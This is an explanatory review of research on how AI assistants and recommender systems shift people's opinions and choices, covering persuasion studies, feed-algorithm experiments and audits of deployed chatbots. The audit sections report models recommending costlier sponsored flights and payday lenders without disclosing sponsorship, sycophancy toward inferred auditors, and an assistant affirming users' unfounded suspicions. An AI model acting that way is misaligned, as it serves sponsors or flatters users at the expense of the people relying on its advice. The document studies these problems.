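In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who used the biased assistant moved towards its position but the control group didn't, so the passage of time and repeated questioning can't explain the shift.

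Most people who saw the biased suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced them. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others immediately afterwards.

Like the Habermas Machine's agreement score, these attitudes to policies combine beliefs with preferences. Williams-Ceci says the experiments can't identify the mechanism. People may have adjusted their views to match what they had written, or inferred their views from it. The AI's arguments may also have been fresh in their minds. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers some support for the last explanation. It found that people who write with an opinionated assistant search their memories less for ideas and spend more of their effort judging and developing the assistant's ideas. If that explanation is right, the shift in attitudes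 may fade once other arguments come to mind again.

### Summaries that nobody asked to be slanted

An assistant can favour a viewpoint that its developer didn't choose. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and of 1968 student protests that called for courses on the history of ethnic minorities. The summaries came from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o, and all of GPT-4o's were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

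| Source of the summaries | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no instructed slant | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, instructed liberal slant | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, instructed conservative slant | 3.36 |

GPT-4o's ordinary summaries shifted readers' opinions by a tenth of a point compared with Wikipedia, or 0.14 standard deviations. Writing with the biased autocomplete had shifted opinions several times as far on a five-point scale, although on a different topic. The overall result for ordinary summaries is fragile, because they had no clear effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when Shu and colleagues analysed each group separately. Summaries written with an instructed liberal slant shifted opinions in all three groups, while those with a conservative slant had a clear effect only on conservatives.

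GPT-4o's account led to more liberal answers than Wikipedia's did, but Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline, so the experiment doesn't show which account was fairer. The researchers asked for opinions only after the reading, so they can compare groups but can't tell how much any individual's opinions changed.

### When persuasion is the AI's only job

The effects are larger when the AI's only task is to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which AI systems or humans tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, the AI raised agreement by about 13 points. Elite competitive debaters, whom the researchers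 paid to prepare and promised bonuses for success, raised it by 8.3 points.

When the researchers made the AI write messages as short and as slowly as a human's, it no longer did better than debaters who had practised against it. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI usually wins by supplying more information faster. An autocomplete tool that offers 24 words at a time can't work that way, so limiting how much an AI can write might make the debater less persuasive but have little effect on the writing assistant.

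The two settings also differ in how easily people can recognise persuasion. Someone who has just rated a policy and then talks to an AI that argues about it can see what the conversation is about and argue back, but someone who wants a novel or needs to finish an essay may not think of the AI's help as an argument. We therefore can't use the 13-point figure to predict how much an assistant will influence people when promotion is secondary to the task.

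### Which warnings work

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested two kinds of disclosure just before European rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI took effect. They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. They chose policies on which earlier research had found people relatively easy to persuade. Some participants saw no disclosure, some saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and others saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

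Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure and by 13.1 with the AI label. The AI label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98 percent of participants in every group knew they had talked with an AI. Among people who had read the instructions, support still rose by 6.3 points, about half as much, even though they argued back more and thought less of the campaign's methods.

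Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot, but outside an experiment, some people might leave after reading such a notice. The notice also depends on the campaign being honest about its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that people may pay less attention to the notice after seeing it many times.

The effect of a warning also depends on whether it says which side the AI favours. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale, but by only 0.86 among people who first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party, a 28 percent reduction in persuasion. These participants also wrote and argued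 more. A general warning that didn't say whom the bias favoured reduced persuasion significantly less than the partisan warnings did.

Here a belief changed, and by most economists' standards it changed for the better. A warning that protects people from a sponsor's influence can also make them reject a correction.

Warnings may also help when a task has a right answer. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells with a simulated AI that gave wrong advice about one kind of sample. In the second phase, people who had been warned about possible AI errors misclassified 15 percent of those samples, compared with 24 percent for those who had used the AI without a warning and 6 percent for those who had worked without the AI from the start.

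A warning may not help even if it tells people something new about what the AI is trying to do. Book buyers knew that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and people who used the writing assistant knew that it was biased, but neither warning clearly helped.

The book buyers may not have minded that the recommendations were sponsored, since all the books were popular and a recommendation can be useful even if somebody paid for it. The writers may have had no good way to resist. In both experiments where a warning weakened a chatbot's persuasion, people responded by arguing more, which is hard to do with an autocomplete tool that suggests phrases halfway through one's own sentence. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same warning to people who discuss a topic with a biased chatbot and people who write about it with a biased autocomplete tool.

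### How long the shifts last

The book experiment covered a single shopping session, and the writing experiments didn't follow people after the survey. The few studies that followed up with participants looked at AI that talked with people about their views.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot still influenced people's moral judgements 14 to 16 days after they talked with it. But only 47 people, with an average age of 22 to 23, completed the follow-up, and the researchers say they can't tell what happens over months. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after five to ten months and found that their AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The AI had also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers, but about four and a half months later the researchers could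 no longer detect any effect on donations.

Together, these results suggest that the influence of one conversation can last for weeks but mostly disappears within a year. An assistant that people use every day is more worrying than a single political chat, because it can renew the influence before it fades. Repetition might instead make people suspicious, and none of these experiments tested which happens with a sponsored assistant.

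The best evidence of a change in what people want is about their desire for AI itself. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for such a conversation in future. Their choice is closer to a preference than an opinion about fracking is, because they compared two things they could have. This preference also benefits the company that runs the AI, even if nobody instructed the model to encourage it. However, participants chose immediately after the conversation, and the researchers note that the experience may simply have been fresh in their minds.

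To look for more lasting change, the same researchers worked with OpenAI on a study in which people talked with an AI daily for a month. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal issues, non-personal issues or whatever they liked. In the sponsor experiment, random assignment shows that the persuasive instructions caused people to choose different books, but they chose in one sitting, while the chatbot was still trying to persuade them. A longer experiment could give some people a sponsored assistant for a month and others a neutral one, then have everyone choose from a new catalogue without an assistant. Researchers could then see whether the first group had come to prefer the kind of book the sponsor sells.

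## Experiments with recommender systems

A recommender system mostly just picks which films, posts or products a person sees first, whereas a sponsored chatbot argues for a product. But the recommender may make these choices many times a day for years.

### Balancing stakeholders with a ranking score

A streaming service wants to please its viewers and make money, and it also has to find an audience for the studios that supply its films. A common way to balance such goals is to add up several predictions for each viewer and title, each multiplied by a weight:

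score = w₁ · click + w₂ · satisfaction + w₃ · revenue + w₄ · supplier exposure

The first two terms are the chance that the viewer opens the title and how much they will probably enjoy it. Revenue is what the service expects to earn, and supplier exposure is higher for titles whose makers have had little attention. The title with the highest score goes at the top of the screen.

Suppose the service has three titles to offer a viewer called Omar. Each prediction is a number from 0 to 1. Clicks and satisfaction each have a weight of 1, while revenue and supplier exposure each have a weight of 0.5.

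| Title | Click | Satisfaction | Revenue | Supplier exposure | Score | Score if the revenue weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.70 | 1.80 |
| Thriller | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.50 | 1.65 |
| The service's own sitcom | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.45 | 1.90 |

Omar sees the documentary first and the sitcom last. If a manager raises the revenue weight to 1, the sitcom moves to first place, although Omar's tastes and the titles haven't changed.

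Both orders are compromises between what Omar wants and what other parties want, and the weights determine how much his wants count. A platform can give them very little weight. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz, 2025) models a policy that recommends a poorly suited product to some picky consumers.

The predictions depend on what Omar has watched, so they change as he watches more. Suppose he watches the sitcom every evening for a month, and his predicted satisfaction with it rises from 0.4 to 0.7. With the revenue weight back at 0.5, the sitcom now scores 1.75, which is higher than the documentary's score, and the service no longer has to choose between pleasing Omar and making money.

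As with Joan's kettle, the records can't show why this happened. Omar may have come to enjoy a kind of comedy that used to bore him, learned that the show is better than its poster suggested, or been too tired to look past the top of the screen. Researchers need experiments to separate these explanations.

### Displayed ratings and people's own ratings

One way to test whether people's tastes have changed is to ask them about something they have just tried, because they no longer have to guess what it is like. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments of this kind. In two of them, people rated a television programme straight after watching it, and seeing a recommender's predicted rating still moved their own ratings closer to it. Psychologists call this anchoring, where a number that people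 have just seen influences the number they give.

A viewer who sees a predicted rating of 4 and then gives a 4 may have enjoyed the programme more because they expected to. Or they may have enjoyed it just as much as they would have anyway but been unsure whether to give it a 3 or a 4, in which case the prediction changed their stated preference but not how much they liked the programme. Researchers could check by asking them a week later, without showing any ratings, which of several programmes they would like more of.

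A follow-up paper, *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019), cites evidence that recommendations influence people's economic behaviour as well as their ratings. This makes it less likely that people are only confused about the rating scale, although a buyer who doesn't know what something is worth may also rely on the number they are shown. The paper investigates whether displaying ratings differently would reduce the bias.

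Anchoring also distorts the data that recommenders learn from. Suppose a system predicts that a viewer will rate a programme 4, when the viewer would otherwise have rated it 3. After seeing the prediction, the viewer rates it 3.5. The recorded error is 0.5 instead of 1, so the system looks twice as accurate as it is. If the developers then train the system on the 3.5, it will recommend more programmes like that one.

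### The MovieLens experiment

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) studied the role of information on MovieLens, a free website where people rate films and see predictions of how they would rate others. MovieLens is non-commercial and doesn't stream films, so it has no financial reason to promote one film over another.

For each of 1,006 users, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into sets of three with nearly equal predictions. They randomly assigned one film from each set to a group that the site could recommend, one to a group it would only ask about, and one to a control group. Over about six months in 2021, returning users filled in short surveys that showed posters of films from the first two groups. Users gave the rating they expected each film to deserve and said how sure they were.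 The home page then recommended eight films from the first group.

Some films appeared only in surveys, which drew users' attention to them without recommending them. If recommendations worked only by reminding people that a film exists, these films should have done as well as the recommended ones.

| How the researchers counted viewing | Control | Survey only | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter measure, with checks on when the user saw the film | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
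| Any new rating | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.6% |

On the stricter measure, attention alone made almost no difference, and a recommendation more than doubled the chance that someone watched the film. On the looser measure, attention accounts for nearly half of the effect. The stricter measure is probably the better guide, since a survey may remind people to rate a film they saw years ago. Even so, the comparison can't fully separate endorsement from attention, because recommended films stayed on the home page until the user completed the next survey and so got more attention than the others.

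Aridor and colleagues then looked for an effect on beliefs and found none on average, either on how sure people were or on how close their expectations came to the site's prediction. Beliefs changed only when users had been unsure to begin with. For a user with the highest uncertainty the scale allowed, a recommendation moved their expected rating about 0.05 points closer to the site's prediction, on a scale that goes up to 5. The researchers consider this a cautious test, because a user whose expectations rose a lot may have watched the film, which removed it from the comparison.

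Recommending a film also raised the share of users who opened its details page from 1.2 to 5.7 percent. Users who had opened the page ended up about 0.19 points closer to the site's prediction, a larger change than a recommendation produced directly. However, these users chose to open the page and may have differed from those who didn't.

The belief questions covered only films that people had not seen, so they can't show whether a recommendation changed how much someone liked a film after watching it, which the anchoring experiments measured. Aridor and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare their findings with a 2003 study by Dan Cosley and others, who asked about films people had seen. None of these experiments measured both beliefs and liking in the same people, so we can't tell from them whether recommendations change beliefs more than liking.

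Information can still have a lasting effect on what someone watches. MovieLens users were more certain about films that resembled ones they had already watched, and people were more likely to watch films they felt certain about. If a service gets Omar to watch one sitcom, he will have a better idea of what other sitcoms are like, and he may pick them over unfamiliar films that he would have enjoyed just as much. A system that infers taste from viewing would then classify him as a sitcom fan. Aridor and colleagues warn that a platform could use this effect to steer people towards the products that earn it the most.

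The same kind of information can help people get what they already want. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025) reports a large online experiment on product ratings. When everyone agreed on which product was better, ratings steered people towards it and left them better off. When tastes differed, ratings didn't help, just as learning that horror fans love a film doesn't help someone who hates horror. Filtered ratings and algorithmic recommendations did help. A recommender that raises Omar's satisfaction may therefore have matched his tastes better without changing them.

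### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

Political posts are a harder case, since people return to the same subjects every day and the posts often try to persuade them. In a study published in 2023, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one during the 2020 US election. The chronological feed changed how much political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

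In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that this result understated the effects of algorithms. If an algorithm changes people when they first use it and the change lasts, switching it off later won't reveal that change. X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, so the researchers could test switching the algorithm on as well as off without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one feed or the other for an average of seven weeks.

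Of these users, 1,206 had been on the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 on the algorithmic one. The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Switched the algorithm on | Switched the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
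| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Did not have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

Every change in the first column is statistically significant, but none in the second is, even though the second comparison included three times as many people. When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Reading GPT-4o's historical summaries instead of Wikipedia's moved people about as much, but in the opposite direction and on different questions.

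Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed also had a slightly larger share of liberal posts, more posts from political activists, and far fewer from news organisations (11.3 percent against 26.7). These differences help explain why turning the algorithm on shifted opinions, but not why turning it off left them unchanged.

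Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed explain this. New users of the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. People who left the algorithmic feed kept following mostly the same accounts. In a small subsample, the researchers checked what people would have seen on the chronological feed at the end of the study. Those who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed would have seen 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those who had not.

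This would also fit the results of experiments in which people gave up Facebook. Leaving the platform cuts people off from the accounts they follow, and the 2018 experiment found less polarisation. A similar experiment in 2020 found a drop in support for Trump, but the drop fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that the people who started on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it. They were slightly older and more educated than the rest and used X more often. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but they may also differ in ways that a survey doesn't capture, such as how strongly they react to posts they didn't ask for. The effects also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

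Policy priorities are the outcome in the table closest to a preference, because participants ranked the issues they cared about. But someone who has read a lot of posts about crime may rank crime higher only because they now think it is more common.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether hostile posts cause affective polarisation, which means hostility towards people in the opposing party. They changed only exposure to those posts, whereas switching between feeds changes many things at once.

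In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their algorithmic feeds. A language model checked every political post for eight kinds of content, including contempt for the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four of them. These posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. After three days without changes, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and added extra ones for others for seven days. Two control groups kept their usual feeds.

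Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The plausible range for the first figure is 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties.

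The first intervention cut exposure to flagged posts by 91 percent, while the second raised it by only 23 percent, yet the effects were about the same size. Adding hostile posts may have more effect than removing them, or the estimates may be too rough to compare.

The reordering also affected people's moods. In surveys shown inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more reported about five points more. These differences were no longer clear by the final survey. As with the biased autocomplete tool, the influence did not depend on people noticing it, since three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

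A platform could build this into its ranking score by adding a term for hostility with a negative weight. That would serve the public's interest in less hatred between parties by changing how users feel about each other. The platform might lose little engagement, as Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. But people who saw fewer hostile posts liked and reposted slightly less often, and a company with millions of users could detect a difference too small to detect in an experiment of this size. If the weight on engagement is large enough, even a small loss of engagement could keep the hostile posts at the top.

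### Why the results differ

Length of exposure doesn't explain why some experiments found effects and others didn't. Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings about the other party in one week, while Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation after seven weeks. Switching X's algorithm on for seven weeks changed people's opinions, but switching it off for the same period did not.

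The choice of which outcome to measure matters more. In the X experiment, users' views on current issues changed but their party loyalty didn't. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily than political identity, which may take longer than a few weeks to change. A study that measured only party loyalty would have found no political effect from X's algorithm.

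The two X experiments also changed feeds in different ways. The reordering removed or added exactly the posts that the researchers expected to cause hostility. Turning on the algorithm brought in more activists, but also more entertainment and fewer news reports, and some of these changes may have cancelled each other out. According to Piccardi and colleagues, showing people more posts from the opposing side reduced polarisation in one earlier large field experiment and increased it in another. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed the second result in their simulated recommender, so its strategy of provoking users may work on some real people and fail on others.

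Platforms and periods also differ. People use X for politics more than they use most other platforms, and roughly half the posts in the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political. An algorithm has less political content to rank in a feed full of holiday photographs. A company can also change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone.

Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of YouTube's algorithm and Google's search engine that found little evidence of filter bubbles, which are feeds that become more and more one-sided. Such studies measure what people see, which doesn't show whether their views change, since a fairly balanced feed can still change minds and a very one-sided one may not.

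### Years of use and other people's feeds

These experiments on political feeds lasted weeks or months, but many people have used the same platform since they were teenagers. If one week with fewer hostile posts makes someone two degrees warmer, that doesn't mean a year would have 52 times the effect. The effect may level off once they are used to the calmer feed, fade as the anger did, or grow. The influence of one conversation with a chatbot mostly disappears within a year, but someone who follows an activist sees a new post every day, and each one may lead them to follow another account.

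Slow change also means that neither group in the X experiment can provide a baseline free of the algorithm's influence. By 2023, three quarters of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed, some perhaps for years. Even a chronological feed shows posts from accounts that people may have discovered through the algorithm.

Participants can also influence each other, which distorts the measured effect. Suppose Lena is in the group with fewer hostile posts and becomes three degrees warmer towards the other party. She then shares fewer angry posts, so her friend Marc, who is in the control group, becomes one degree warmer. Researchers who subtract Marc's change from Lena's will report an effect of two degrees, although the calmer feed moved Lena by three. If Lena's new opinions instead irritate Marc and make him colder towards the other party, the researchers will overestimate the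 effect on Lena.

People who write posts also respond to the algorithm. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so anyone who wants an audience has good reason to write what the algorithm promotes. When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand readers, the writers don't change what they post. If X changed the feed for everyone, they might, and readers would see different posts whichever feed they used.

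Researchers could catch more of this by assigning whole groups of friends to the same feed, or by assigning new users on the day they join and surveying them for years. Both would be much easier with the platform's cooperation, but that raises doubts about independence. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X for that reason, which left them with a smaller sample and, for most participants, only self-reports of which feed they had used.

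## Audits and usage records of deployed assistants

The researchers in the book and essay experiments set up their own assistants. Researchers can also audit commercial models, which means sending them scripted requests and recording whose interests the answers serve. A company can study its records of conversations between its users and its assistant.

### Booking a flight

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, audited 23 language models acting as booking assistants. In the instructions, the researchers told the models that the company earned a commission on certain airlines, and encouraged them to favour those airlines without requiring it. A scripted customer then asked the model to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other. The researchers picked the sponsored airlines at random in each trial, so a model's bias toward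 a particular airline can't explain the results.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular flight, and the model could bring up a sponsored alternative. In a third, a customer in financial trouble asked for advice. The model had instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit.

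| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored alternative | Did not disclose the sponsorship when it did so | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% | over 60% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 31–99% | 61–76% | over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% | over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% | over 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 56–90% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

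The ranges cover richer and poorer customers, and models that did or didn't reason step by step before answering. The figures for how often Claude brought up a sponsored alternative are uncertain, because the paper's text gives 28 to 50 percent while its table gives the higher numbers shown here.

A model that behaved well in one test did not always behave well in another. Claude almost never recommended a payday lender, but it almost never told customers that a flight was sponsored. GPT-5.1 never advertised a study service to a student whose maths problem it had just solved, whereas Claude did so in 25 percent of cases and Grok in 47 percent.

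The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But Grok described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one about 95 percent of the time. Since the sponsors were chosen at random and their flights cost more, an assistant that only informed the customer would have described the sponsored flight more favourably at most half the time.

### Richer and poorer customers

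On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64 percent of well-off customers and 49 percent of disadvantaged ones. To find out what drove their choices, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the customer had and what commission the company would earn, and fitted this formula to the recommendations:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β · (c − c′) / w + γ · r · c′)

Here c is the price of the ordinary flight, c′ the price of the sponsored one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model with a high α tends to recommend the sponsored flight whatever the circumstances. A model with a high β responds strongly to the extra cost as a share of the customer's wealth, and one with a high γ responds strongly to the commission. An extra $300 is 75 percent of the wealth of someone with $400, but only 0.15 percent for someone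 with $200,000.

Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. Many already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate, so the inconsistent response doesn't show that they gave little weight to the company's interests. When the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the more expensive one 21 percent of the time.

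One can defend charging the rich more, since they will miss the money less. Wu and colleagues worry that customers might then have to pretend to be poorer to get honest advice. In the second test, some models instead brought up the expensive alternative more often with disadvantaged customers.

### Following instructions or taking sides

The travel blog View from the Wing objects, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, that the models only followed their instructions. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, and that a wealthy traveller may gladly pay more for a better airline.

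The point about price is fair, and Wu and colleagues accept that travellers also care about things like timing. The point about instructions explains less, because all the models received the same encouragement and responded very differently to it. In the loan test, the instructions allowed promotion only when it was necessary for the user's benefit, and a payday loan seems unlikely to meet that condition often.

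Wu and colleagues also told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Most then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though many still did so sometimes. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases over 90 percent of the time. The paper doesn't explain why, but a company evidently can't assume that telling a model to put customers first will make it do so.

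Customers may be able to protect themselves by asking for a table that puts the two flight prices side by side. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test on twelve models and report that a request of about thirty tokens (roughly two dozen words) defeats the sponsored recommendations. This helps only people who think to ask, and the readers in the book experiment mostly didn't notice which books the chatbot was promoting.

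Only two of the twelve models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were from the original audit, because Maier and colleagues could no longer access the audit's other models a month after it was published. An audit can therefore become outdated before anyone has checked it.

Sponsors can also reach a model through the tools it uses, the subject of *Ads for Agents* (2026). That paper cites Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), whose subtitle attributes sponsorship bias to the role a model is given.

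### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT early in 2026 and was still expanding them in October. The company says the ads are separate from ChatGPT's answers and don't influence them.

If OpenAI keeps that promise, the flight audit doesn't describe ChatGPT's ads, because Wu and colleagues put the sponsorship into the instructions of the model that writes the answer. The audit shows what could happen if a company removed that separation or another company built its chatbot without it. A travel site that runs its assistant on one of these models could add sponsorship instructions with a few lines of text.

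Outsiders could test the promise by asking the same questions through accounts with and without ads and comparing the answers. They would need to ask each question many times, because a chatbot's answers vary anyway. Even if the answers were identical, the ads themselves might change what people want. OpenAI could test that by withholding ads from a random group of users.

### Shareholders, customers and employees

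Companies also use language models to help make decisions that affect many stakeholders. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested whose interests a model puts first when nobody tells it whom to favour. Park compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and respect its developer's values.

Each version considered eight business decisions, including where to cut costs, whether to pay a dividend and how to respond to a crisis. In the cost-cutting case, shareholders want deep cuts, employees want no layoffs, customers want the same quality of service, communities want to keep local jobs, and the fifth request is to protect the firm's sustainability programmes. The model ranked the five requests from highest to lowest priority, 50 times for each decision.

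| | Before alignment training | After alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Average rank of shareholders | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| Average rank of customers | 2.88 | 1.88 |

Employees also moved up in the ranking. To measure how unequal the priorities were, Park gave five points for first place, four for second and so on, and converted the points into shares that add up to 1. He then added up how far each share was from 0.2, the share each group would have if all were equal. A model that gave the same ranking every time would score 0.4. The score was 0.316 before alignment training and 0.300 after, so training changed who came first but left the priorities about as unequal as before.

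Park concludes that when a company buys an AI system, it also takes on the developer's priorities, usually without knowing what they are. The evidence for the rankings comes from one small model, and a forced ranking makes any model look partial. Equal shares also aren't obviously the right standard, since a decision about dividends concerns shareholders more than it concerns the neighbours.

In a separate test, Park gave GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 twenty decisions with two options each. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can keep producing or stop to find the cause. When the wording was neutral, both models chose the more cautious or considerate option every time. Park then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors to each decision, which made 60 combinations. GPT-5 mini usually chose the other option in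 15 of them, and Claude did so in one.

These models seem hard to push into favoring a company, but GPT-5 Mini recommended payday lenders in every trial when Wu and colleagues had it answer with minimal reasoning. Park's questions state the conflict openly, while Wu's loan test puts the sponsor's interest in the background instructions and the customer's in the question. A model may protect people better when it is told that their interests are at stake.

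Some models may not detect a conflict between goals. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) gave five models a business ethics questionnaire, and all five strongly agreed that social responsibility and profit are compatible.

A model's developer also has a stake in what the model chooses. *The Quiet Bundling* reports tests in which coding assistants chose a company's software kit for building an AI feature. Claude chose the kit made by its developer, Anthropic, more than 80 percent of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. When the researchers said that the competitor's product was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude didn't. Nobody had instructed either assistant to favour its maker. Each may have seen more examples of its maker's kit in training, so the result doesn't show that anyone intended the preference.

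### Why an audit can't show a change in preferences

The flight audit shows that many models will push a sponsored product, but its customer is only a few lines of text, so the audit can't show whether the pushing changes what people buy or want. The book experiment shows that such pushing can change what people choose, but not that they end up wanting something different.

A model's apparent priorities may also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that models adapt their answers to political questionnaires to suit the kind of person they infer is testing them. A model might therefore treat a researcher's scripted customer differently from a real one, a problem that records of real conversations avoid.

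### A week of conversations with Claude

Anthropic has published the largest study of this kind. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for three ways a conversation might lead someone away from reality or from their own values.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate these distortions with a person who must decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The assistant might convince them that the forest is worthless scrubland, which would distort their beliefs. It might pressure them into thinking that economic needs should come before the environment, even though they don't value things that way, which would distort their value judgment. Or it might write them a letter to the council that doesn't express their view, which would distort their action. These categories roughly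 match the distinction between belief, preference and choice, but Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean the principles that guide a person across many situations, which are deeper than a liking for glass kettles.

A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, such as when the assistant confirms an unfounded suspicion or when a user asks it to decide who is right in a quarrel. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" in each category. Other steps grouped and summarised similar conversations so the researchers could study patterns without reading people's chats.

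Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but both were above one in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

The rates depended heavily on the topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5 percent each for health and for society and culture. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which made up around 40 percent of all use.

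The assistant seldom invented things. More often, it agreed with what users already suspected, for example that relatives or the police were secretly watching them. In conversations about value judgments, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about them. In conversations about actions, it wrote complete messages that users apparently sent unchanged. Users usually asked for these judgments and messages, and few disputed them.

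Many of these conversations concern a conflict between two people, but the assistant, unlike the Habermas Machine, gets only one person's account. If it tells a user that their partner is manipulative, it does so without the partner's account to compare. Taking the user's side satisfies their wish for support, but it makes the disagreement harder to settle and may leave the couple further apart.

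### Signs that someone had changed

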